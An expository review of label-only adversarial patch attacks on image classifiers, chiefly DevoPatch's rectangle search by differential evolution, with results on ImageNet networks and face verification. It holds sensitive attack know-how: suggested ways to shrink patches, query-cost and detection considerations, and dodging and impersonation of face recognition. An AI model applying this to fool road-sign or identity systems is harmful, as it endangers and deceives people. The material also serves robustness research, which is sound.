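# Adversarial patch attacks that use only the predicted label

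## What an attacker can learn from a predicted label

An adversarial patch is an altered region of an image that makes an image classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that computes a score for every label on a fixed list, such as "banana" or "stop sign", and returns the label with the highest score. The attacker can change the pixels within the patch by any amount but must leave the rest of the image alone, much as a sticker covers only part of a road sign. Much of the other research on fooling classifiers deals with changes that are spread across the whole image and too faint for a person to see.

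In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) gave the example that later work refers back to. They put a printed sticker on a table beside a banana. VGG16, a standard classifier, labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. They made the pattern by repeated small corrections, each of which raised the probability of "toaster" over random photographs, with the patch at random positions, sizes and angles. The resulting patch was universal, meaning it worked on many images, including images not used to make it. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which was much less effective.

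Those corrections require access to the network's internals. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which way to change each pixel of the patch, but an attacker who can only send pictures to a service and read the reply, which may be a single word, cannot.

### Three levels of access

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attackers by how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which Brown and colleagues used to decide how to change each pixel. A score-based attacker lacks that knowledge but can query the model by sending it an image and reading the confidence scores it returns. This attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and seeing how the scores change. A label-only attacker can also send images but gets back only the top label. Researchers also call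 label-only attacks "hard-label" or "decision-based".

A model's owner can hide its parameters and confidence scores, but a classifier has to report its top label to be useful, as Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020) point out in *GRAPHITE*, a paper on attacking road-sign classifiers. Many products already return labels without scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, give the example of Google Photos, which labels users' pictures this way. According to Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, commercial systems leave out confidence scores on purpose, because of privacy rules or the limited resources of a phone.

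An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen wrong label, such as a 30 km/h limit for a stop sign. Targeted attacks are considerably harder. DevoPatch, a label-only method from *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), had to cover an average of 10% of the image for an untargeted attack on one network and about 24% for a targeted one.

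### The patch as a formula

Call the correctly classified picture that the attacker alters the victim image, x. The mask M is a grid of zeros and ones, one entry per pixel, with a one wherever the patch replaces the picture. The replacement content is δ. The patched image is then

x' = (1 − M)·x + M·δ

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel: a zero in M keeps the victim image's pixel, and a one takes the pixel from δ. Patch area is the share of ones in M, in per cent. A 50-by-50 square on a 224-by-224 image covers 2,500 of 50,176 pixels, or about 5%.

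For a targeted attack, Chen and colleagues state the aim as changing the fewest pixels while the classifier f still returns the target label:

minimise |M| subject to f(x') = target label

Here |M| is the number of ones in the mask. In an untargeted attack, the condition is instead that f(x') differs from the true label. In both cases, the attacker must choose the patch's location, shape and content together. A 224-by-224 image has 2^50,176 possible masks. Feng and colleagues proved that finding the best mask of limited size is NP-complete, so in practice every usable method is a heuristic that does not guarantee the smallest patch.

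### Why a label gives so little to go on

In this invented example, an attacker wants a classifier to label a picture of a stop sign "speed limit 30" and has two candidate patches to compare.

| Image | Score for "stop sign" | Score for "speed limit 30" | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 95% | 2% | stop sign |
| Patch A | 90% | 5% | stop sign |
| Patch B | 55% | 40% | stop sign |

A score-based attacker knows to keep patch B and improve it, while a label-only attacker gets "stop sign" for both patches and has no reason to prefer either.

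An attacker who sees only the label also can't tell the two patches apart by their loss, the number that an attack tries to reduce. When the scores are available, the loss is the highest score among all labels other than the target, minus the target's score. It is 0.85 for patch A and 0.15 for patch B, and the attack succeeds once it drops below zero. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) gives the label-only version, in which the reported label counts as 1 and every other label as 0. The loss is then 1 for both patches, and it can only be 1 or −1.

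A loss based only on the predicted label is flat across the space of possible images, except for sudden drops. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) illustrates this with a small three-layer network, whose loss is continuous when computed from scores but changes in discrete steps without them. Most search methods take a small step, check whether the loss improved, and step again. Where the loss is flat, the check shows no change. For masks, Feng and colleagues explain that changing one pixel hardly ever changes the label, so an attacker who tests pixels one by one cannot tell which ones are important.

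Information theory puts a ceiling on what each query can yield. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), which deals with attacks on language models, defines the leak as the mutual information, in bits, between the visible reply and the property that the attacker wants to infer. The definition carries over to images. In a targeted attack the reply settles one question, whether the image got the target label, and a yes or a no carries at most one bit. It carries a full bit only when the two answers were equally likely beforehand. If one candidate in a hundred would succeed, a reply is worth about 0.08 bits on average, and at one in a thousand about 0.01. (Strictly, the reply names one label out of many, and a change from "stop sign" to "yield" does tell the attacker something. Attacks that record only success or failure throw this away.)

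An attacker who starts with an unaltered victim image and tries random patches will therefore learn little, because nearly every query will show only that the patch failed.

### Starting from an image that already succeeds

The Boundary Attack got round this by starting with an image that the model already assigned to the target class and moving it towards the victim image. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, presented it at ICLR 2018 as the first effective label-only attack on deep networks that could handle natural photographs. Earlier attacks mostly started with the victim image and altered it until the label changed.

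In each round, the attack first takes a random step sideways, staying the same distance from the victim image, and checks whether the predicted label is unchanged. If it is, the attack takes a small step towards the victim image and checks again. It discards any step that changes the label. One run started from a photograph of a dalmatian and moved towards a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would have seen a cat with no trace of the dog, but the network still returned "dalmatian".

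The attack adjusts the size of its sideways steps so that about half of them keep the label. Brendel and colleagues chose this rate because it means the boundary between the two classes is nearly straight on the scale of the step. A yes-or-no reply also gives the attacker the most information at this rate.

Even so, in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, another standard classifier, the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million predictions per image before it converged. A well-known gradient-based attack by Carlini and Wagner produced changes of similar size with 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations. Liu and colleagues later called the Boundary Attack pioneering and attributed its high query count to its blind search.

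The Boundary Attack makes small changes across the whole image. A patch attack can follow the same plan, but it needs a different measure of progress, such as patch area. The attacker pastes a target-class image over the victim image, then uncovers as much of the victim image as possible while the model still predicts the target label. DevoPatch does this by shrinking a rectangle, and GRAPHITE by cutting the overlay into irregular shapes. The plan is attractive because the attacker can compute the patch area without querying the model. Each query only has to test whether the latest cut removed too much of the overlay, and near the decision boundary either result is plausible, so the label is informative.

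Feng and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding small pieces of the target-class image to an untouched victim image. Almost every piece scored about 0%, so they could not rank the pieces. When they removed pieces from a full overlay, the score fell by different amounts depending on the piece, which made ranking possible.

### Counting successes

Feng and colleagues scored each altered image using only the classifier's predicted labels. They simulated many views of the image, varying the viewpoint and lighting, and recorded the share that the classifier still gave the target label. This share, which they call transform-robustness, gives a label-only attacker a number that can rise or fall by small amounts.

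Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to copies of an image and used the number that kept the target label as a stand-in for the hidden score. They reasoned that an image well inside the target class keeps its label under more noise than one at the edge. HardBeat, the method in *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack* (Tao, An and colleagues, 2023), looks for a universal patch, so it pastes one patch on a set of images and counts how many get the target label. If patch A flips 12 images in 100 and patch B flips 31, the attacker keeps patch B.

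The grading takes many queries. With random noise or random views, a share p estimated from n replies has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At n = 100 and p = 0.5, that is 5 percentage points, so a hundred queries will not reliably separate a candidate at 50% from one at 55%. Tao and colleagues allow 100 images and 50,000 queries, which is enough to test 500 candidate patches once on every image.

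Ilyas and colleagues measured how many queries targeted attacks need when they can change the whole image. With full scores, the attacks succeeded 99.2% of the time with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, they succeeded 93.6% of the time with a median of 49,624. With the label alone, success fell to 90% and the median rose to 2.7 million, so most of the extra queries came from losing the top label's score. The label-only result comes from 100 images and an early method, and it should not be taken as typical of attacks today. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

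Counting how many views get the target label also fails when none of them do. The attacker learns no more about which changes help from a count of zero in a hundred than from a single failure. Feng and colleagues ran into this problem when they added pieces to the victim image. GRAPHITE therefore both counts over views and starts from a full overlay of the target-class image.

### Success rate, patch area and query count

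Papers on patch attacks report the attack success rate (the share of attempts that cause the misclassification the attacker wanted), the patch area, and the query count (the number of predictions the attacker requested). The query budget is the maximum query count allowed. An attacker can usually improve one of the three reported figures by letting another get worse, so a good result on one may come with a bad result on another.

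Chen and colleagues varied how many candidate patches DevoPatch keeps at a time. Untargeted success was 100% at every setting, so the success rate alone does not show how much the settings differed. The average patch area fell from 16.48% to 8.08%, while the average query count rose from 769 to 4,164.

A low query count can mislead just as easily. One of the trial versions that Feng and colleagues built before GRAPHITE needed only 5,500 queries on average and reached a transform-robustness of about 98%, but its mask covered 97% of the image. The attack had more or less replaced one road sign with another, then stalled because its estimated gradients had dropped to zero. Another trial version reduced the mask to 24% of the image, but it used 920,000 queries and its results worked in only 1.5% of the simulated views.

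Patch area is perhaps the easiest figure to misread, because Chen and colleagues, for example, average it over successful attacks only. They tested plain-coloured images in place of photographs of the target class. In targeted attacks, the white image almost never produced the target label, while the photographs always did. Yet the white image has the better averages, with a patch area of 0.24% and about 120 queries, against 23.78% and 1,262 queries for photographs.

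Reported query counts may understate how many queries a real attacker would make. Chen and colleagues record the query at which the smallest patch was found, out of a budget of 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. A real attacker would not know that no smaller patch would follow, and might keep paying for queries. Ilyas and colleagues report that one commercial service charges $2.40 or more per thousand queries after the first 2,500, which puts a million-query attack at about $2,400. Long runs of near-identical images can also trigger a service's fraud detection.

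## Starting from an image of the target class

DevoPatch copies every pixel of its patch from one photograph that the model already assigns to the target class, so the attacker doesn't have to search for colours. In the formula x' = (1 − M)·x + M·δ, Chen and colleagues replace δ with this photograph, which leaves only the mask M to choose. They restrict the mask to a rectangle, which is defined by two opposite corners. A 224-by-224 image contains about 620 million such rectangles, which is too many to test one by one but far fewer than the 2^50,176 masks of arbitrary shape.

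DevoPatch copies pixels from the photograph to the same position in the victim image. If the photograph shows a dog's head in the upper left corner, a patch containing the head must also go in the upper left corner, even if the attacker wants to cover an object at the lower right. DevoPatch cannot move or shrink the head, so the choice of photograph also limits where a useful patch can go.

### Why the success rate is 100%

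A rectangular patch that covers the whole victim image replaces it with the target-class image, which the model has already given the target label. Without further queries, the attacker therefore has a patch that succeeds, although it is too large to be useful.

Chen and colleagues try to start with a smaller rectangle. They draw random rectangles whose edges lie in the outer 35% of the image on each side, so that a first rectangle covers about 42% of the image on average, and keep those that produce the target label. If more than ten draws fail, they use a rectangle that covers the whole image. The search then keeps only rectangles that produce the target label, so an attack that has succeeded cannot later fail.

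Under these rules, a patch that covers 90% of the image counts as a success just like one that covers 3%. A 100% success rate is therefore almost useless for judging how vulnerable a model is, and patch area is the more informative result. Even the average area can be small when a few patches are very large. The share of victim images that a patch of, say, 5% can flip would be more useful to someone defending a model.

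### Random draws, internet pictures and plain colours

Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice of starting photograph matters by attacking the same 1,000 images five times on ResNet-152, a standard classifier, with newly drawn photographs each time. Every attack succeeded. In targeted attacks, which started from photographs of the target class, the average patch area was 22.77%, with a standard deviation of 0.60 percentage points across the five draws. In untargeted attacks, which started from a photograph of a random wrong class, it was 9.86%, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. They concluded that the choice of photograph has very little effect.

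That is true of the average, but differences between photographs largely cancel out over 1,000 images. If the draws are independent, a spread of 0.60 points in the average implies one of about 0.60 × √1000, or 19 points, for a single victim image. Five draws give only a rough estimate, but it suggests that one photograph of a dog may need a much larger patch than another. For untargeted attacks, the same calculation gives about 2 points.

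An attacker could therefore gain a lot by trying several photographs and keeping the smallest patch. Five photographs would take about 6,200 queries, about an eighth of the 50,000 that Chen and colleagues allow, provided the attacker stops each run soon after the patch stops shrinking. This estimate is based on their targeted attacks, which took about 1,230 queries on average to reach the smallest patch. They nevertheless reject the approach as infeasible because it multiplies the number of queries.

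The photograph can come from outside the data that the model's owner used. Chen and colleagues collected 100 pictures from the internet and compared them with pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs from which they took their victim images. Starting from the internet pictures produced slightly larger targeted patches on ResNet-152 (25.55% against 24.10%) and smaller ones (26.34% against 29.80%) on ViT-B, a network that processes an image as a grid of tiles. With so few pictures, differences of this size could be due to chance. The attacks always succeeded with both sources, so an attacker needs only one picture to which the model gives the target label.

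In untargeted attacks, plain rectangles of white, blue, green, yellow or pink succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. Their average areas were 13.5% to 15.3%, compared with 10% for photographs. Most of the untargeted effect therefore seems to come from hiding part of the victim object, and the content of a photograph only reduces the area needed by about a third. Plain colours almost never worked in targeted attacks because they don't guarantee a first success. The network gives a white image one particular label, which is rarely the one the attacker wants.

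It is unclear exactly how rarely the plain colours worked. Their success rates are listed as 0.07 to 0.12 per cent, but 0.07% of 1,000 images is less than one image. If the entries are fractions, 70 to 120 attacks succeeded, but 7 to 12 successes would fit the area and query columns better. The average area is supposed to exclude failed attacks, but the printed areas of 0.24% to 0.44% are what 7 to 12 patches of about 35% each would give if averaged over all 1,000 images, with failures counted as zero. If so, the printed areas are very small because most attacks failed, not because the patches were small.

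### Is the model just recognising the target object?

In *Copy and Paste*, Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019) cut out the most recognisable parts of target-class images, pasted them into the victim image, and started a version of the Boundary Attack from the result. The median query count fell from 5,485 to 1,541, and to 1,028 after they tuned the attack. Some of the pasted images met the definition of a successful attack before the Boundary Attack began, and one, containing a piece of a garter snake, took a single query. Diehl and colleagues themselves raised the objection that if an attacker pastes a dog's head over a quarter of a picture of a car, a model that returns "dog" is arguably right. They concluded that an image in which a person can see both a car and a dog "should not be considered adversarial", and that benchmarks should let a model report more than one object.

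Brown and colleagues had already suggested why pasting works. A photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as correct during training, so the network has to learn to pick out the most salient item. On this account, the network classifies the image as a dog if the pasted dog's head stands out more than the car.

Chen and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence on this question. The first comes from Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to draw a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to a label. For an unaltered victim image, the map for its own label centred on the victim object, while for a patched image, the map for the target label centred on the patch. This confirms that the patch causes the wrong label, but the map would look the same whether the network had recognised a piece of a dog or responded to an accidental pattern.

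They also tested whether a patched image made to fool one network gets the target label from two other networks with different designs. For comparison, they made patches with Brown and colleagues' white-box method, using the same masks.

| Made against | Tested on | DevoPatch, targeted success | White-box patch, targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ViT-B | 10.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | Mixer-B | 14.6% | 0.2% |
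| ViT-B | ResNet-152 | 18.2% | 0% |
| ViT-B | Mixer-B | 18.2% | 0% |
| Mixer-B | ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 0% |
| Mixer-B | ViT-B | 15.5% | 0% |

A pattern that exploits the quirks of one network should rarely fool another, while every network should classify a real piece of a dog as a dog. The transfer results therefore favour the objection, but the zeros are weaker evidence than they seem because Chen and colleagues made each white-box patch against a single network. A patch that Brown and colleagues trained on four networks together also fooled a fifth if it was large enough.

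At least four in five DevoPatch patches failed to carry over to other networks, but this is weak evidence against recognition. The search had trimmed each patch until one network only just returned the target label, so a slight difference between networks would be enough to lose it. Testing the same patches before the last stages of trimming would be more informative.

The reply to this objection is that the victim object is usually still there and the label is still wrong for the task. A targeted patch leaves about three quarters of the image uncovered on average, although the covered quarter may include much of the object. A driver who sees a stop sign with a piece of a speed-limit sign stuck to it will still stop. If a car's classifier returns "speed limit 30", the car may endanger people at the junction, even though the classifier recognised something real. In a photo library, however,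 "dog" is a good label for a picture of a dog and a car.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation set, from which Chen and colleagues took both their victim images and their main set of target-class images. They found that 33.3% of the pictures have more than one valid label. They count any valid label as correct, so "dog" would be correct for a patched picture of a car if annotators could recognise the dog in it.

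### Tests that would separate the two readings

A quick test is to show the model the patch by itself. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) includes a similar check in a white-box search for ordinary photographs that cause a chosen wrong label when pasted into another picture. The search discarded every photograph for which the network ranked the target class among its ten most likely labels. Many of the remaining photographs still worked. For example, pasting a cat into pictures of photocopiers made the network label them as printers.

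The pasted photographs covered about 15% of the image, at random positions. Of 50,000 that passed the search, 6.9% caused the target label in at least half of the attempts. As a control, Casper and colleagues pasted crops from the centre of real target-class images, and 10.4% of these did the same. Pictures of other things came fairly close to real pieces of the target object, so recognition of that object cannot fully explain why pasted patches work in general. The result comes from pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse. When the researchers tried to make the network label clothing as traffic objects, only one photograph in 1,000 worked in at least half of the attempts. Their filter also let through some lookalikes, such as African elephants that made the network label hippopotamuses "Indian elephant".

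The same check would work on DevoPatch with only the top label. A researcher could paste each finished patch onto a plain background and have the model classify the result. If the model predicts the target class, the patch contains enough of the target object for the model to recognize it. If it predicts another class, the wrong label on the victim image depends on how the patch combines with the rest of that image, so it is harder to call recognition.

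Human labels are still needed to tell whether a person would agree with the model. People who have not seen the original would look at the patched image and name its main object. If most name the target, the attack has changed what the picture shows, but if most name the victim object, the model has made an error that people don't make. Chen and colleagues report no such test. The annotation scheme of Volkov and colleagues would suit one, because it labels any object that a person notices immediately as "dominant" and allows a picture to have several such objects or none.

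The test would need a control group of unaltered pictures with two objects. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) compared models with annotators on such pictures and found many in which the models predicted the ImageNet label although the annotators considered another object the main one. Some disagreement between people and models is therefore normal even without an attack.

### Choosing a better starting point

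*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a targeted label-only attack on the whole image. The attack raises or lowers every colour value in the victim image by the same amount and searches for which values to raise and which to lower. It starts with a pattern that moves each value towards the corresponding value in a target-class image. This pattern contains only the direction of each change, not its size, so following it does not reproduce the target-class image and may never reach the target label. On ImageNet, patterns from target-class images reached the target label 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for patterns from unrelated images.

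Because a single pattern often fails, GuidedRay produces many. It rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to the target-class image, and tests each resulting pattern with one query until one succeeds. Having several target-class images helps even more. On ImageNet, the share of attacks that succeeded within 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% with one image to 57.9% with three, 71.4% with ten and 77.4% with thirty. The rate can vary because Yuan and colleagues, unlike Chen and colleagues, count a success only if no colour value changes by more than a fixed amount (a fifth of the full range on ImageNet). *CGBA* (2023), another whole-image attack, also improved significantly when it tried a few target-class images and started from the one that required the smallest change.

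A target-class image also needs preparation if the attack does not change pixels directly. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that alters the compressed code from which an image generator rebuilds a picture. Encoding the target-class image as is gave a poor starting point, because the rebuilding step adds back details of the victim image, which distort the target. The attack has to subtract those details first.

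Extra target-class images might reduce the area of the patch, though they cannot raise a success rate that is already 100%. An attacker could paste the same medium-sized rectangle from each of thirty photographs, using one query for each, and run the full search only on those that still get the target label. Rescaling and shifting the photographs would also remove DevoPatch's restriction on where the dog's head can go. Similarly, Diehl and colleagues made 50 versions of each victim image with pasted pieces of random size and position. They ranked these by distance from the original, which takes no queries, and usually found one that worked among the first ten. But like Yuan and colleagues, they measured the change to the whole image rather than the area covered by a patch, so the saving in patch area is a guess.

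DACES, an untargeted method from Duwe, Münz and Hoos's *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, starts from the victim image instead and needs no other picture. It makes 23 candidates per round by adding random noise, and increases the noise each round until at least one candidate gets a wrong label. It then starts to reduce the change. The success rate is again 100%, since the noise can keep growing.

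An equivalent patch attack would start with a small rectangle and enlarge it until the label changes. This could save queries on victim images whose label a small patch is enough to change. The results with plain colours suggest that this would work in untargeted attacks, but Duwe and colleagues tested only noise, not patches. It looks less promising for targeted attacks because, as Feng and colleagues found, nearly every small piece fails, so the attacker cannot tell which rectangle to enlarge.

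## Shrinking a rectangle by evolutionary search

Once the attacker has picked a photograph, DevoPatch still has to choose four whole numbers: the row and column of the rectangle's upper left and lower right corners. It searches for them with differential evolution, a general search method that keeps a set of candidate solutions, called a population. Each new candidate is made by adding the difference between two existing candidates to a third.

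*Differential Evolution* (Storn and Price, 1997) presents a search method designed for problems without usable gradients. Two of its test problems resemble a label-only patch attack. One is a step function, which is flat except for sudden jumps, much like a loss computed from labels. The other has its minimum in a corner of the permitted region, where going further would violate a constraint. The smallest successful patch is similarly at a limit, because trimming it further would make the attack fail. Differential evolution needed an average of 849 evaluations to solve the step function and 925 to solve the corner problem. One rival method needed 90,258 and 2,116, and another needed 354 and 11,864. Of the three methods, only differential evolution found the minimum of every problem in the comparison.

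### Ranking rectangles by area

Differential evolution needs a number, called the fitness, by which to rank its candidates. Chen and colleagues define it so that lower is better:

fitness = number of pixels covered, if the patched image gets the target label

fitness = infinity, if it does not

In an untargeted attack, the first line applies to any wrong label.

DACES, the whole-image attack that starts from noise, similarly scores each candidate by its distance from the original image, plus a very large or infinite penalty if the attack fails. Duwe and colleagues warn that such a penalty gives no guidance when every candidate fails, because it adds the same amount to every score. DevoPatch avoids this problem by filling its population with rectangles that already succeed. Its infinite penalty only keeps failed rectangles out, and the successful ones are ranked by area alone.

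Chen and colleagues also tried basing the fitness on how much the pixel colours change instead of how many pixels change. On ResNet-152, the average targeted patch grew from 23.78% of the image to 24.64% or 25.77%, depending on the formula. They suggest that the colour-based fitness draws the patch towards places where the two pictures already look alike. A patch there can cover a large area while changing the colours little.

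The population normally holds ten rectangles. DevoPatch draws each one with its edges in the outer 35% of the image and uses the whole image if too many draws fail. In the published procedure, this takes at most 13 queries per rectangle, or 130 for all ten.

Storn and Price advise starting with candidates that cover the whole range of possible solutions, but DevoPatch's first rectangles all contain the same central square of about 69 by 69 pixels. A small patch near the edge of the image can therefore appear only later in the search. Still, a wide margin works better than a narrow one. When Chen and colleagues restricted the edges to the outer 5% of the image instead of the outer 35%, the average untargeted patch grew from 10.00% to 12.69% of the image, and the query count was almost the same.

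### One step of the search

In each step, DevoPatch takes the smallest rectangle in the population, v_best, and draws two others at random, v_j and v_q. It combines them coordinate by coordinate:

new rectangle = v_best + γ(v_j − v_q) + noise

The noise is −1, 0 or 1, drawn separately for each of the four coordinates. The mutation rate γ sets how strongly the difference counts, and is normally 1. Here is one invented step on a 224-by-224 image, with each corner given as (row, column):

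| | Upper left | Lower right | Height × width | Area in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_best | (60, 50) | (170, 160) | 110 × 110 | 12,100 |
| v_j | (58, 52) | (174, 165) | 116 × 113 | 13,108 |
| v_q | (61, 49) | (172, 163) | 111 × 114 | 12,654 |
| v_j − v_q | (−3, +3) | (+2, +2) | | |
| v_best + (v_j − v_q) | (57, 53) | (172, 162) | 115 × 109 | 12,535 |
| After noise (+1, 0, −1, −1) | (58, 53) | (171, 161) | 113 × 108 | 12,204 |

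DevoPatch now pastes the new rectangle on the victim image and queries the model. Suppose v_j is the largest rectangle in the population. If the model returns the target label, the new rectangle replaces v_j, even though the new rectangle is slightly larger than v_best. If the model returns any other label, the population stays the same and the attacker has used up a query.

The result depends heavily on chance. Of the 81 possible combinations of noise, only one would have produced a rectangle smaller than v_best here. But if DevoPatch had drawn v_j and v_q in the opposite order, the difference would have changed sign, and the new rectangle would have covered 11,655 pixels even before the noise. Because the better direction isn't known in advance, the search tries both over many steps and keeps the rectangles that are improvements.

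Some of these queries are unnecessary. DevoPatch discards any new rectangle that is at least as large as every rectangle in the population, whatever label the model predicts. The attacker can calculate the area without a query, but the published procedure queries the model anyway. Skipping these queries would not change the final patch, though it is unclear how many there are. DACES does choose which of its candidates to query, and Duwe and colleagues report that this allowed 80% more rounds of search with the same number of queries.

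### Changes to the standard method

The method of Storn and Price normally adds the difference to a randomly chosen candidate, not to the best one. It then combines some coordinates of the result with some from an existing candidate, a step called crossover. Chen and colleagues replaced crossover with noise because crossover can put a rectangle's corners in the wrong order, for instance by taking the top edge from one rectangle and a higher bottom edge from another. On ResNet-152, their versions of both steps reached smaller patches faster than the standard ones.

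DevoPatch also uses a different replacement rule. In standard differential evolution, each new candidate competes with one existing candidate, so a large rectangle in an unusual position can survive for a long time if the candidates compared with it fail. DevoPatch always removes the largest rectangle, so the population consists of the ten smallest successful rectangles found so far. This probably speeds up the shrinking, but it also removes rectangles that might have led to a better part of the image. The comparison on ResNet-152 did not test this change.

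### Results on three image classifiers

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class, on each of three networks. ResNet-152 is a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring regions of an image. Mixer-B divides the image into tiles, as ViT-B does, but combines them differently. Every attack succeeded, as the starting rule guarantees. The table gives the average area of the final patch and the side length of a square with the same area.

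| Network | Untargeted area | Equivalent square | Queries | Targeted area | Equivalent square | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10.00% | 71 pixels | 1,350 | 23.78% | 109 pixels | 1,262 |
| ViT-B | 13.84% | 83 pixels | 1,314 | 25.99% | 114 pixels | 1,257 |
| Mixer-B | 14.76% | 86 pixels | 1,337 | 25.54% | 113 pixels | 1,275 |

The attack takes little computation. Running 10,000 queries on each of the 1,000 images took 6.33 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.3 milliseconds per query.

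Chen and colleagues conclude that ViT-B and Mixer-B are more robust than ResNet-152, probably because dividing the image into tiles limits the influence of any one region. The untargeted results support this fairly well, with patches 38% and 48% larger than on ResNet-152. In targeted attacks, where the patch is a piece of an image of the target class, the patches were only 9% and 7% larger, which is hardly a defence.

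The areas also show only how small a patch DevoPatch found, and smaller patches may be enough too. The figure of about 25% is therefore an upper bound on the average area that a targeted attack needs, although Chen and colleagues call it a "lower bound". With other settings, their own search reduced the average on ResNet-152 to 21.22%.

### Why the search stops early

The query counts show when the patch area stopped falling. On ResNet-152, the untargeted attacks reached this point after about 1,350 queries on average and spent the rest of the 10,000-query budget without finding a smaller patch. Chen and colleagues present this as fast convergence, but their parameter tests show that the search usually had not found the smallest patch that works.

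On ResNet-152, a targeted attack ends with a patch more than twice as large as an untargeted attack's, yet their query counts differ by fewer than 100. The count depends much more on population size. With 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 rectangles, the search stopped improving after roughly 130 to 150 queries per rectangle in both kinds of attack. This suggests that the count mostly reflects how long the rectangles take to become nearly identical, regardless of the attack's difficulty.

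At the start, two rectangles can differ by up to 77 pixels at the same edge, so adding their difference to a third can move it a long way. These differences shrink as small rectangles take over the population, and Chen and colleagues report that they are often just one pixel by the time the search converges. With γ = 1, a new rectangle then differs from the best by only a pixel or two at each edge. If no such neighbour is both smaller and successful, the search is stuck, even if a much smaller patch would work elsewhere in the image.

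Ranking by area makes this more likely. DevoPatch ranks two rectangles of the same size equally, even if one barely keeps the target label and the other would keep it after losing ten more rows. Without scores, it cannot distinguish them and may discard the more promising one.

There are two simple ways to keep the rectangles different for longer. The attacker can use a larger population, or can raise γ, which stretches the gaps. (γ has to be a whole number because the coordinates are. At γ = 0.5, a gap of one pixel could round down to nothing.) Chen and colleagues tested both on ResNet-152:

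| Edges drawn from | Rectangles | γ | Untargeted area | Queries | Targeted area | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer 10% | 5 | 1 | 16.48% | 769 | 29.47% | 739 |
| Outer 10% | 10 | 1 | 12.16% | 1,327 | 25.45% | 1,317 |
| Outer 10% | 30 | 1 | 8.08% | 4,164 | 22.29% | 4,125 |
| Outer 35% | 10 | 1 | 10.00% | 1,350 | 23.78% | 1,262 |
| Outer 35% | 10 | 2 | 7.75% | 6,488 | 21.50% | 6,205 |
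| Outer 35% | 10 | 3 | 7.32% | 7,295 | 21.24% | 7,062 |
| Outer 35% | 10 | 4 | 6.91% | 7,083 | 21.22% | 6,909 |

Raising γ from 1 to 4 reduced the average untargeted patch from 10.00% to 6.91% of the image, equivalent to shrinking a square from 71 to 59 pixels on a side. The patches DevoPatch normally finds are therefore well above the minimum size. In targeted attacks the reduction was smaller, from 23.78% to 21.22%, and nearly all of it came from the first increase in γ. This may be because a rectangle from a single photograph has to cover at least about a fifth of the image on average to produce a chosen label.

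Chen and colleagues kept the default, γ = 1, because the higher settings took about five times as many queries. An attacker may care more about the greater risk of detection than about the money, since at the price mentioned earlier 7,100 queries cost about $11 and 1,350 are free. A researcher who uses the default setting to measure how vulnerable a model is will underestimate the vulnerability.

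The minimum for untargeted attacks may be lower than 6.91%. If this test also had a budget of 10,000 queries, many searches were still improving near the end, since the last improvement came at query 7,083 on average.

*Diversity Enhancement for Micro-Differential Evolution* (2015) describes the same trade-off. Small populations save evaluations but lack diversity, so they are more likely to settle on a poor solution (premature convergence). The paper mentions randomising the factor that DevoPatch calls γ as one simple remedy. In *Unleashing the Potential of Differential Evolution through Individual-Level Strategy Diversity* (2026), however, most standard versions of differential evolution improved little as their populations grew, while a version that gave each candidate its own random strategy and settings improved steadily. Those tests involved 10 or 20 unknown numbers, whereas DevoPatch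 has four and clearly benefited from more rectangles.

An attacker could combine these ideas by drawing γ at random for each new rectangle, so that the search makes mostly small trims with occasional long jumps. This is only a guess, but it might give much of the benefit of γ = 4 with fewer queries. Storn and Price recommend a range of 0 to 2 for their version of γ, and they used values from 0.5 to 0.9 in their comparison with the two rival methods. DevoPatch's normal setting is already high by that standard, and 4 is far outside the range. γ = 4 still worked well, which suggests that the population loses its variety quickly when γ is smaller.

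### Face verification

A face verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person. It computes a similarity score and answers "same" if the score is above a threshold and "different" otherwise. A label-only attacker sees only that answer. In a dodging attack, the attacker wants the system to answer "different" for two photographs of one person, and in an impersonation attack, the attacker wants it to answer "same" for photographs of two different people.

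Chen and colleagues tested DevoPatch on three face recognition networks, each more than 99% accurate. For each kind of attack, they used 400 pairs of photographs from two collections, LFW and CelebA, and all the attacks succeeded. The patch came from a photograph of another face, which in the impersonation attacks was the face of the person the attacker wanted to pass for.

| Collection | Network | Dodging area | Queries | Impersonation area | Queries |
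|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | ArcFace | 11.13% | 1,016 | 12.28% | 960 |
| LFW | CosFace | 7.02% | 1,041 | 11.40% | 1,025 |
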